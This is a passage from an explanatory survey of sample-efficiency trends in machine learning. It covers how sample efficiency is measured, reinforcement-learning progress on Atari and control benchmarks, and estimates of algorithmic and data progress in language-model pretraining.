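# Sample efficiency trends in machine learning and whether they limit progress in data-poor domains

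## What sample efficiency means and how it is measured

Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, is how little data a machine learning system needs to reach a given level of performance. The data might be labelled photographs for a photo sorter, games for a game-playing program, or text for a language model. Two systems can perform equally well after learning from very different amounts of data, and the one that used less is more sample-efficient.

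Sample efficiency matters most where data is expensive or scarce. A computer can play an old video game millions of times for almost nothing, and the web holds trillions of words. But medical tests and robot trials cost money each time, and only a limited number of fragments survive in some ancient languages. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) gives these as examples of fields that better data efficiency might open up. Some writers also treat sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026).

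### Fixing the score

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defined the quantity as

$$\text{sample efficiency} = \frac{1}{S},$$

where S is the number of samples that a given algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task. An algorithm that gets there after 50,000 samples is twice as sample-efficient as one that takes 100,000. The definition has three arguments (task, score, algorithm), and a claim that leaves one of them out is incomplete.

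One could instead fix the amount of data and compare scores. Tucker and colleagues defined data efficiency this way, as the performance a system achieves for any given data input, and some benchmarks do the same. The Slowrun benchmark, which *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes, fixes the training text at 100 million tokens and leaves computation essentially unlimited. Dorner objects that score differences are hard to interpret. A hundred extra points may be trivial in one game and require a new strategy in another, and nobody knows whether 200 points is "twice as good" as 100 in any useful sense. Needing twice as many samples to reach the same score, however, means half the efficiency in every game.

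The two definitions measure the same change along different axes. On a plot of performance against data, a more efficient learner's curve lies further left and higher. Tucker and colleagues call the leftward shift the access effect, because people with less data can reach the same performance, and the upward shift the performance effect. The two shifts can differ greatly in size. Near a performance ceiling the curve is almost flat, so a learner that halves S might raise the score at fixed data by only half a percentage point.

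In practice, researchers read S off a training curve, at the point where the curve first reaches the chosen score. Random fluctuations can make S too low. S also covers only the final run. Dorner cites OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2. A rerun with the finished design took less than a third as long as the original training, during which its developers kept changing the network. Anyone who also has to collect real data for the failed attempts needs more data than S indicates.

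### What counts as a sample

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In **pretraining**, the first and longest training stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a large corpus. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. Each token counts as one sample, and performance is usually measured by the loss, the average prediction error on text the model has not seen (lower is better). A model that makes four epochs, or full passes, over 100 billion unique tokens processes 400 billion tokens in total. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that repeated tokens may help a model memorise rare facts but are not equivalent to fresh samples. When text is the scarce input, sample efficiency should be measured in unique tokens.

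**Fine-tuning** is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. The samples may be labelled examples, such as sentences in which an annotator has marked the names, or demonstrations, which are step-by-step records of an expert doing a task. One demonstration can take an expert a day to produce and run to thousands of tokens, so a dataset with very few demonstrations can still contain a fair number of tokens.

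In **reinforcement learning**, a system trains on the rewards its own actions or answers receive. For a game or a robot, the usual sample is an environment step, which is one action and its result. Researchers count frames for Atari games. DQN, an early deep-learning system, trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second. (Dorner's paper says 38.6 hours, apparently a mistake for days.) Language models make whole attempts at a task, called rollouts. One common algorithm, GRPO, generates hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task, according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, so training on 10,000 tasks can take millions of rollouts.

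During **in-context learning**, a model adapts to a task using material in the prompt, and its weights don't change. The samples are the worked examples in the prompt or, in an interactive task, the actions the system takes while learning how the task works. A system that masters an unfamiliar puzzle after 300 moves has S = 300 by this measure, regardless of how much data it was trained on.

The same system often needs few samples by one count and many by another. *PashtoCorp* (2026) reports a multilingual model that its developers pretrained further on 1.25 billion words of Pashto and then fine-tuned to recognise names, using at most 100 labelled sentences. The extra pretraining helped most at 50 sentences, where it raised the score by 27 percent relative to the same model without it. The model thus used few labels but a large amount of text, and its accuracy was still low. With all 100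 sentences, it scored 21 out of 100 on the standard accuracy measure. Robots that practise in simulation likewise use little real-world interaction but many simulated steps.

The same accounting problem arises in measuring how efficiently people learn. By Patel's figure, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. The forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) treats those hours as fine-tuning after roughly two decades of pretraining. It is legitimate to count only the new samples when asking how much data a capable system needs for a new task, and to count everything when asking how much data it took to build the system from nothing.

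### Samples and computation

Training also consumes computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs), single additions or multiplications. For the transformer, the standard design for language models, the usual estimate is

$$C = 6ND,$$

with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain where the six comes from. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another 4N. Repeated tokens cost as much as new ones, so with U unique tokens and R repeat passes the formula becomes C = 6NU(1 + R), the form that *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) uses.

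A developer with a fixed compute budget C has to divide it between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Training is compute-optimal when the division gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find that division and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by comparing Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives about 5.9 × 10²³ operations for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher, so their compute budgets were roughly equal. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher on a large range of tests.

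The switch to Chinchilla's allocation improved compute efficiency, meaning that a given level of performance required less training computation, but it did not improve sample efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the switch reduced computation by a factor of 1.75 to 4, depending on scale. The saving came from training smaller models on more tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens, so the switch raised S while lowering C.

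Developers have since raised the ratio of training tokens to parameters much further. They overtrain models, meaning that they use more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, usually because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter. The table *Training tokens per parameter*, from the research institute Epoch AI, lists 214 for Meta's Llama 3-70B. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports a current median of 1,040 among models of 1 to 10 billion parameters that use all their parameters for every token. These ratios overstate how much data language models need. Up to a point, a developer short of text could reach the same loss by training a larger model on less of it, though that model would cost more to run.

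More computation can also reduce the number of samples needed. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, kept the amount of text fixed and set no limit on computation. They combined repeated passes over the text and larger models with stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage memorising), and averaged the predictions of several models. From fitted curves, they estimated that at 200 million tokens this recipe could, at its limit, match the baseline with 5.17 times less data. In reinforcement learning, researchers retuned Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, to update its network more often per frame, and it then needed over ten times fewer samples to reach the same score. One such version used 32 times the computation on each sample, according to Dorner.

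### When the learning curves cross

The score chosen in Dorner's definition can determine which of two algorithms counts as more sample-efficient. Suppose, in an invented example, that after n thousand samples algorithm A scores 60n/(n + 10) and algorithm B scores 100n/(n + 50). A improves faster at first but levels off at 60, while B levels off at 100.

| Score to reach | Samples for A | Samples for B | More sample-efficient |
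|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,000 | 21,400 | A, by 2.1 times |
| 50 | 50,000 | 50,000 | neither |
| 55 | 110,000 | 61,100 | B, by 1.8 times |
| 70 | never | 116,700 | B, with no finite ratio |

Comparing A and B at a fixed amount of data instead would not help, because the ranking depends on the amount. A leads 30 to 17 at 10,000 samples, but B leads 67 to 55 at 100,000. A is therefore more sample-efficient only for target scores below 50, which a report with only one score would not show.

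Dorner found that LASER, a game-playing algorithm from 2019, had an unusually straight training curve. It scored very well after 200 million frames but reached the lower scores of earlier systems no sooner than its rivals did, so a trend line based on those lower scores misses its improvement. Huang and colleagues compared a standard transformer with a design that feeds its top-layer output for each token back into the input for the next, and found that which one needed less computation depended on the amount of unique data per parameter. With a budget equal to two passes of the standard model over the text, the feedback design needed 8 percent more computation at 12.5 unique tokens per parameter and 44 to 48 percent less at 400. They report the saving in unique data as a separate multiplier, which is good practice.

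As the bottom row of the table shows, a system that never reaches a score has no S at that score, so any trend over time has to use scores that old systems could reach. Such a trend leaves out the solving of previously unsolved tasks, which Dorner concedes one could count as the larger part of progress.

### Better learner or better data

The next example also uses invented numbers. It fixes the score at 60 on a single test and the model size at one billion parameters, and varies the training recipe (architecture, optimiser and settings) and the corpus. The filtered corpus is a selection of the more useful pages from a web crawl.

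| | Unfiltered corpus | Filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 100 billion tokens | 40 billion tokens |
| New recipe | 50 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |

The corpus is the same within each column, so the halving of S there shows that the new recipe is a better learner. The recipe is the same within each row, so the 2.5-fold fall in S there comes entirely from better data. Computation falls in both cases, because N is fixed and C = 6ND. It drops from 6 × 10²⁰ operations to 3 × 10²⁰ with the new recipe, and to 2.4 × 10²⁰ with the filter. A fall in computation alone therefore does not show whether the learner or the data improved. Comparing only an old model with a recent one follows the diagonal, where the fivefold fall in S combines both effects.

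If the filter kept one token in ten, it needed 400 billion tokens of raw text to produce the 40 billion used for training. Training on the unfiltered corpus would have taken only 100 billion. In that case, filtering saves training computation but uses four times as much raw text, which makes it a loss when raw text is scarce.

Filtering can count as part of a better learner if the system does the selecting itself, both systems start from the same pool, and the count covers whatever is scarce in that pool. For example, a program that picks which X-rays a doctor should label learns better *per label* if it reaches the target after 1,000 labels and random picking takes 5,000. Tucker and colleagues use a broader definition of data efficiency that includes better sensors and transfer from other datasets. This is sensible for a company asking whether a product is feasible, but when used to judge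 whether learning algorithms have improved, it credits them with gains that come from better sensors.

Loss can't be used to compare corpora, because some text is easier to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* fitted a loss floor of 1.84 to one web corpus and 1.69 to a more heavily filtered version, a difference that was not due to a better learner. Patel and Han avoided this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by building the grid above with real model recipes and public corpora from 2019 to 2025, and scoring every model on the same ten fairly easy benchmarks. However, their multipliers measure savings in computation, so even this design does not give S directly.

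Much of the literature on AI progress deliberately combines improvements in algorithms with improvements in data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) defines software progress as the reduction in training computation needed for the same capability "through better algorithms or data". In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge objects to the common label "algorithmic progress" for these combined gains and wants forecasters to model compute, algorithms and data as three terms. Studies of sample efficiency have to separate algorithms from data, because software progress can be several times a year while S stays the same.

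Dorner found that, with the task, score and source of data held fixed, S halved every 4 to 24 months in games and simulated control, depending on the task. Patel doubts that the training of recent AI models has become much more sample-efficient. Whether S is low enough for a data-poor field depends on how many records the field has, as well as on the learner. If S fell tenfold, from a million demonstrations to 100,000, a field with 500 would still have far too few. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded trajectories for every job, which might take decades to collect. It argues that automated researchers would first invent a learning algorithm that needs far fewer.

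## The trend in reinforcement learning on games and control tasks

Researchers have trained programs on the same Atari games for more than a decade and often publish the whole training curve, so sample efficiency is easier to track over time in reinforcement learning than in any other field. The main direct measurement of this trend, by Dorner, uses those curves and covers 2015 to 2020.

### Dorner's doubling times

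Dorner started from papers he already knew, went through the 30 most relevant Google Scholar results citing each benchmark, and followed citations until he found no new papers. He used published training curves rather than rerunning the systems, and some of the curves were second-hand. For example, he took those for DQN and several other systems from the Rainbow paper.

Dorner looked at three groups of tasks. In the 57 Atari games, the system receives only the screen image. In state-based control, it moves a simulated body, such as a two-legged "cheetah", and receives the exact state of the simulation. In pixel-based control, it does similar tasks from images. Atari scores are human-normalised, so zero is the score from random play and 1 (or 100 percent) is the average score of professional game testers after about two hours of practice. Dorner used the median score over the 57 games.

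For the date of each paper, he noted the fewest samples any system had needed up to then, and he fitted an exponential curve to these values. A paper that set no new record adds another data point at the old value, so a long period without a record lengthens the estimated doubling time. Double DQN, Dueling DQN and C51 in the table are successors of DQN.

| Task and target score | Doubling time of sample efficiency |
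|---|---|
| Atari, score of DQN | 11 months |
| Atari, score of Double DQN | 10 months |
| Atari, score of Dueling DQN | 15 months |
| Atari, score of C51 | 18 months |
| State-based control | 5 to 24 months, 11 on average |
| Pixel-based control | 4 to 9 months, 5 on average |

Some of these figures are less reliable than others. The record for the fewest samples needed to reach C51's score changed only once in three years, so the 18-month estimate is based on very little data. The pixel-based benchmark dates from 2018, so Dorner had only about two years of results for it. If the trend on one of its walking tasks continued, a system would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years. Dorner considers this most likely impossible, so the exponential trend has to break down.

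While the number of samples needed to match an old score fell, the number that researchers used rose much faster. The most ambitious projects used 200 million frames per game in 2015 and later 90 billion, which is equal to 47.6 years of play. This was a 450-fold increase, with the number of frames doubling about every 7 months. Faster hardware and parallel simulators made this practical. DQN took 9.5 days to train on its 200 million frames, while MuZero, a 2019 system, trained on 20 billion in 12 hours.

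The best median score doubled about every 12 months with no limit on frames, but every 23 months among systems that used 200 million frames. Dorner attributes roughly half of the progress to using more samples and the other half to better algorithms and more computation. These doubling times are uncertain because few systems set records, but judging learning algorithms by the best scores, regardless of frames used, would have overestimated their progress by about a factor of two.

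Progress was also uneven. There was almost none in 2016, and C51, which came more than a year and a half after Dueling DQN, was only marginally better. In 2017, researchers began to predict the whole distribution of future rewards instead of the average, and several improvements followed quickly. In 2020, Dorner found nothing that beat the 2018 record for sample efficiency on all 57 games.

Two further caveats suggest that Dorner's doubling times are too optimistic as a guide to other tasks. He chose popular benchmarks, and a benchmark probably stays popular because people keep making progress on it. Robotics benchmarks had attracted so few papers that he couldn't measure a trend. He also couldn't retune the old algorithms. Researchers got large gains in 2019 by retuning Rainbow, with little new insight, which suggests that early systems could have used far fewer samples if anyone had tried.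 If so, part of the trend reflects growing interest in sample efficiency. Dorner doubts that this distorts the trend much, because the early systems did not need many more samples than his fitted curves predict. But he warns that tuning has diminishing returns and that tuned settings often fail to transfer to new tasks.

### Two hours of play

Interest in low-data training led to the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames per game, or about 1.85 hours of play. That is 1/500 of what DQN had and close to the two hours of practice that the human testers got.

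Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) give scores in *EfficientZero V2* for their own system and its predecessors. The last column is a count from their per-game results.

| System | Year | Mean score | Median score | Games above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 2 of 26 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.95 | 1.09 | 14 of 26 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 1.12 | 0.49 | 9 of 25 |
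| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 | 12 of 26 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 | 15 of 26 |

(The individual game scores printed for EfficientZero V2 actually give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, so there is an error somewhere in that table. It doesn't change the ranking.)

Atari 100k fixes the amount of data and compares scores, so these numbers can't be converted into a doubling time. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), which introduced BBF, does allow a rough comparison of sample use. After 50,000 steps, a weakened version of BBF had already passed the scores that many recent algorithms reached after 100,000, so it was at least twice as sample-efficient at those scores.

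Most of the improvement on Atari 100k came before 2022. The mean score more than quadrupled between SimPLe and EfficientZero. Over the next three years, the mean rose another 25 percent and the median rose 18 percent, and EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in one more game than EfficientZero had.

Later papers do not seem to have beaten EfficientZero V2's record. *DyMoDreamer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) claims a new state of the art with a mean of 1.57 and a median of 0.71, both well below EfficientZero V2's scores. Its comparison leaves out BBF and EfficientZero because the paper is about refining world models, a particular family of methods. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) improved on BBF and reported an interquartile mean (the average after discarding the lowest and highest quarters of the results) of 0.96. EfficientZero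 V2's game scores give an interquartile mean of about 1.3.

So progress on this benchmark has slowed since 2024, and arguably since 2021. One explanation is that researchers have turned to other goals. *NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, aims to match methods such as DreamerV3 with much less training time. Other researchers have moved to harder games. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) reports the first system to pass human experts on Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, within 10 million steps, with a score of 58.1 percent. This is progress, but with 100 times as many steps as Atari 100k allows.

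### Games on which people still win

EfficientZero V2's mean score is 2.43 times the human level, but five games (Breakout, Demon Attack, Asterix, Krull and Boxing) contribute two thirds of the total. In Breakout, the system scores nearly 14 times the human level. The mean over the other 21 games is about 1.08, roughly human performance.

People still beat EfficientZero V2 in 11 games, often by a wide margin:

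| Game | Human testers | EfficientZero V2 | Best system in Wang and colleagues' comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 882 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 1,974 |
| Alien | 7,128 | 1,558 | 1,558 |
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 1,136 | 2,385 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 26.7 |

In nine of the 26 games, none of the systems that Wang and colleagues tabulate reaches the human score. On Freeway, EfficientZero V2 scores zero, even though SimPLe scored 20.3 five years earlier. A higher average evidently doesn't mean that a system learns every game from fewer samples.

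Several of the hardest games reward the player only after a long series of correct actions. A system that begins with random moves may never reach the reward, which leaves it nothing to learn from. People already know what doors and enemies usually are, so their exploration is much less random. Atari 100k is easier in this respect because, according to Feigenbaum and colleagues, its 26 games do not require advanced exploration or memory.

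The median and the interquartile mean stop Breakout from dominating the result, but they also ignore changes in the lowest scores. A system could go from zero to 0.9 in Private Eye without any change in its median. The human baseline of 1 is also only the level of a competent beginner, since Dorner cites a median of 44 for human world records on the same scale.

### Replaying old experience

Nearly all the methods that save samples spend more computation on each one. The simplest way is to learn from the same experience repeatedly. DQN and its descendants learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. After a step, the system knows the reward r and the new situation s′. It then moves Q(s, a) towards the target

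$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where γ is slightly below 1 and sets how much later rewards count. In words, the action is worth the reward it just earned plus the value of the best action available next.

The formula also works with older steps, so the system can store its steps in a replay buffer and use each one for many updates. Learning from the actions of an earlier version of the system is called off-policy learning, and Dorner found that off-policy algorithms accounted for almost all the improvements in his data.

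The replay ratio is the number of updates per step of play. DQN makes one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25, and BBF does best at a ratio of 8. Over the same 100,000 steps, BBF makes 32 times as many updates as DQN (800,000 versus 25,000), and each one trains a larger network.

Old experience becomes less reliable as the agent improves, however. To get a more reliable target, many systems add up the real rewards from several consecutive steps before relying on Q for the rest. If those steps are old, the rewards reflect the choices of a worse player. EfficientZero V2 therefore recalculates the value of old situations with its current policy (its rule for choosing actions) and model of the game. It uses the real rewards for fresh experience and early in training, when the model is still poor.

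### Larger networks, resets and ensembles

Heavy replay, which means many updates on a small amount of data, can also make the network less able to learn anything new. BBF therefore resets some of the network's weights at regular intervals. It keeps the replay buffer, so the network can relearn from the stored steps without playing any more. *Bigger, Better, Faster* credits these resets with making high replay ratios possible. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks the larger network as BBF's most important ingredient, followed by the higher replay ratio and then the resets.

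A larger network does not always help. Feigenbaum and colleagues widened BBF's network from about 39 million parameters to 210 million and changed nothing else. Training took about 14 times as much computation, but the interquartile mean fell from 0.84 to 0.72. They think the larger network probably overfitted, learning peculiarities of its small dataset.

They had more success with an ensemble of five normal-sized BBF networks. The target above takes the maximum of several noisy estimates, so it tends to be too high. Averaging five networks reduces the noise if they do not all make the same mistakes, so each network had its own replay buffer and its own priorities for choosing which steps to revisit. The score rose to 0.96, and the ensemble beat ordinary BBF in 15 of the 26 games.

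This took about 8 times the computation of a single BBF. The target for each of the five networks uses estimates from all five, which makes 25 evaluations instead of one. The paper calls the improvement modest. All the experiments used a replay ratio of 2 to save computation. The paper predicts that the ensemble would also gain from a higher ratio, but it reports no test at BBF's best setting.

### Learning a world model and planning in it

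A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment responds to actions. The Dreamer systems use one as a practice ground:

1. The agent plays for a while and stores what happened.
2. A network compresses each image into a short code. The world model learns to predict the next code from the current code and the action, along with the reward and whether the game ends.
3. The model then generates imagined play, 15 steps at a time in DreamerV3. The agent's policy improves by trying out actions in these sequences.
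4. The improved policy plays the real game again and collects new data.

An imagined step uses computation but no real sample. DyMoDreamer, which trains on imagined steps, takes about 5.5 hours on one graphics card to learn from 1.85 hours of play.

The value of this practice depends on the model's accuracy. Burchi and Timofte show that DreamerV3's model of Crafter loses details such as diamonds and arrows, and an agent will not learn to dodge arrows if they are missing from the model it practises in. Their own system keeps a grid of codes for each image, which preserves more information about which objects are where. Zhang and colleagues instead give their model an extra view of the regions that changed since the last frame, so that it doesn't miss small objects such as the ball in Pong. Errors also accumulate over an imagined sequence, and Wang and colleagues suspect that even 15 steps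 may be too many.

A system can also use its model to plan each move. EfficientZero V2 samples several candidate actions, simulates what would follow, drops the weaker candidates and runs its remaining simulations on the better ones. It then takes the best action and trains its policy to choose that action immediately next time, so the network gradually learns the results of the search. Each real step therefore yields a better training target than the agent's own first guess.

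In simulated control, EfficientZero V2 normally uses 32 simulations per decision, and more simulations gave better results on hard tasks such as walking on four legs. The design of the search matters at least as much as the number of simulations, since EfficientZero V2 with only 8 beat an older search method that used 50. TD-MPC2, another planning system, predicts 9,216 imagined states to reach a similar score on state-based control, so the same saving in samples can take very different amounts of computation. Planning can also replace some replay, since EfficientZero V2 has a smaller network and a lower replay ratio than BBF.

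These advantages shrink when data is plentiful. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between EfficientZero V2 and other algorithms narrowed as they allowed the algorithms more interaction with the real environment.

### Dreamer 4 and the status of imagined practice

Minecraft is a much harder test than Atari, because obtaining a diamond takes thousands of decisions with little feedback along the way. DreamerV3 was the first system to obtain one from scratch, without human demonstrations, but it had to play the game to learn. Dreamer 4, from 2025, was trained without playing the game. According to the forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, it learned from 2,500 hours of video of human play, recorded with the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It first trained a world model on the recordings, then practised inside that model, using events marked in the recordings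 to learn which situations to reward.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, and it did much better than earlier systems that imitated players and used 100 times as much data. The model kept most of its ability to predict what an action would do when only 100 of the 2,500 hours of video had action labels. Learning from recordings matters for fields in which trial and error is dangerous but recordings exist. Dorner had expected slower progress in learning from fixed datasets, since better exploration cannot help there. Still, 2,500 hours is over a thousand times the Atari 100k allowance, and the recordings came from people who already knew how to play.

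Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI alignment and the brain, objects to calling such systems sample-efficient when comparing them with people. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 games with a real simulator to learn the rules and had simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would find that interesting but would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how it learns. He adds that people replaying a memory are mostly not paying attention to anything else, so replay takes the place of new experience and adds little to the total.

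The reply is that only real samples are scarce. A robot can break during a real trial, while an imagined trial uses some electricity. Byrnes accepts this when computation is plentiful and data is strictly limited, and calls the tricks "helpful and important" in that case. As with the teenager's driving lessons, the disagreement is mainly about what to count. Imagined steps should count as computation when the question is whether a data-poor task is feasible, but leaving them out of a comparison with the brain would be misleading.

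Imagined practice adds no new facts about the environment, which is a more practical limit than the one Byrnes raises. It can help an agent make better use of a reward it has already seen. But if the agent has never found the reward in Private Eye, its world model has no data showing where that reward is.

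## The trend in language-model pretraining

The best-known estimates of progress in language models measure computation rather than data. Forecasters mostly want to know how fast the cost of a given capability falls, and computation is a large part of that cost. Converting these estimates into numbers of tokens takes a few extra steps, and each one adds uncertainty.

### Estimates from published models

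The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Anson Ho and colleagues compiled the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of text. They found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, that compounds to a factor of about 22,000. This factor is extrapolated from the yearly rate, and Ho and colleagues warn that they never observe a gain this large between any two models in their data.

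Their method does contain an estimate for data. They began with the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size and amount of training data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here E is the loss floor, the second term shrinks as the number of parameters N grows, and the third shrinks as the number of tokens D grows. Ho and colleagues then let both inputs become more valuable over time, so that a token in 2020 counts as several 2015 tokens of "effective data". The doubling time of effective data is

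$$T_D = \frac{\beta_{\text{data}}}{\beta_{\text{year}}} \ln 2,$$

where β_data measures how quickly the third term falls as data grows, and β_year how quickly it falls each year with the data held fixed. Their fitted values are 0.040 and 0.036, which gives 0.77 years, or about nine months. The same arithmetic for parameters gives almost 12 years. Taken at face value, nearly all the progress was in how well models used data.

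This number is unreliable. Neither yearly rate differs from zero at the usual significance level. Raising one and lowering the other barely changes the predictions, so the data determine only the combined rate for computation. In a variant that counts repeated passes over the text, the formula gives a data doubling time of under three months, while parameter efficiency gets worse every year. Ho has since called the split weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed it.

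Even a precise value of T_D would reflect both better learning algorithms and better training data, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose loss on Wikipedia text fell from about 2.1 to 1.7 when its developers included Wikipedia and other high-quality sources in a training set of the same size. In the fitted formula, this drop would appear as a more efficient use of data.

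In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess is now that the computation needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This includes post-training, the stages after pretraining, which the older estimate left out. The studies he reviews have central estimates from 3-fold to about 20-fold a year, with very wide error bars. Most are based on few models, and his own 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given date. One critic, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

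The review also includes a simpler check, which compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, a 2020 model trained with about as much computation. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which implies an efficiency gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. So the gains are real, but Ho finds their total size hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10-fold a year, that means a million-fold difference in efficiency, yet their designs are not that different. He suggests that much of the progress may have come from better data, and that a few algorithmic changes may save more computation as training runs get larger.

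### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the second explanation. They first took a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the transformer design itself, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the individual savings gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

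They then trained transformers and LSTMs at many sizes. Above the loss floor, the transformer's loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.093}$ and the LSTM's to $C^{-0.067}$, where C is training computation. The transformer's curve is steeper, so its advantage keeps growing. It needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM at an easy loss target and 29 times less at a harder one. Extended to a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the curves give the following breakdown:

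| Change | Saving in computation at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's division of the budget | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

This is about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. An earlier version of the paper had 2.23-fold, the figure in Ho's review. On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for 88 percent of the total.

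An estimated yearly rate of efficiency improvement can include gains that came from larger training budgets rather than new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers stopped inventing anything and only trained larger transformers each year, all with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, efficiency would still appear to improve by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers, the efficiency advantage would stay at a factor of two.

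However, this is a very long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 budget is several orders of magnitude larger than any the team used. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction would put the total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. The transformer's growing advantage is much better supported than the figure of 3,360.

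The rows of the table imply different things about sample efficiency. The switch to Chinchilla's division saved computation by using more tokens. Mixture-of-experts, which makes up much of the third row, mainly reduces the computation needed to process each token. Only the move from LSTMs to transformers looks like a large improvement in how much a model learns from the same data, and developers could make that move only once.

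Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data, and their total is smaller than Ho's 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The paper does not claim that data fills this gap, which could also come from tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), many small innovations or errors in the exponents. One of the coauthors rejected the data explanation in a forum discussion, after a writer cited the paper as support for the view that data drove most progress. The gap also puts no upper limit on how much data improved capabilities, because the paper measures loss, and a corpus that makes a model much better at answering questions might hardly change its loss on general web text.

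### Millidge and Byrnes on data

Beren Millidge bases his case for the importance of data largely on experience. Qwen3, a 2025 model family from Alibaba, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that developers test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. He compares this to a child drilled by its parents for one exam since birth, who would do much better on the exam than a child from the jungle but much worse at jungle skills, which nobody tests.

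Millidge also cites spending on data, estimating that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars, mostly from large AI developers. This spending shows that developers value the data, but not how much computation or how many tokens the data saves. Millidge says his post lacks detailed evidence. He also thinks that real algorithmic changes have recently begun to contribute more, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check computes the reward.

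Byrnes tries to quantify a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He guesses that, apart from the transformer, better learning algorithms have improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or around 30 percent a year. He excludes two kinds of progress from this estimate: methods that let models handle long documents, which he considers important but can't quantify, and engineering for particular hardware. Hardware-specific engineering can speed up training a lot, but the gains are limited because no one can use more than 100 percent of a chip.

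As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's project for training a small model cheaply. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall might consist of

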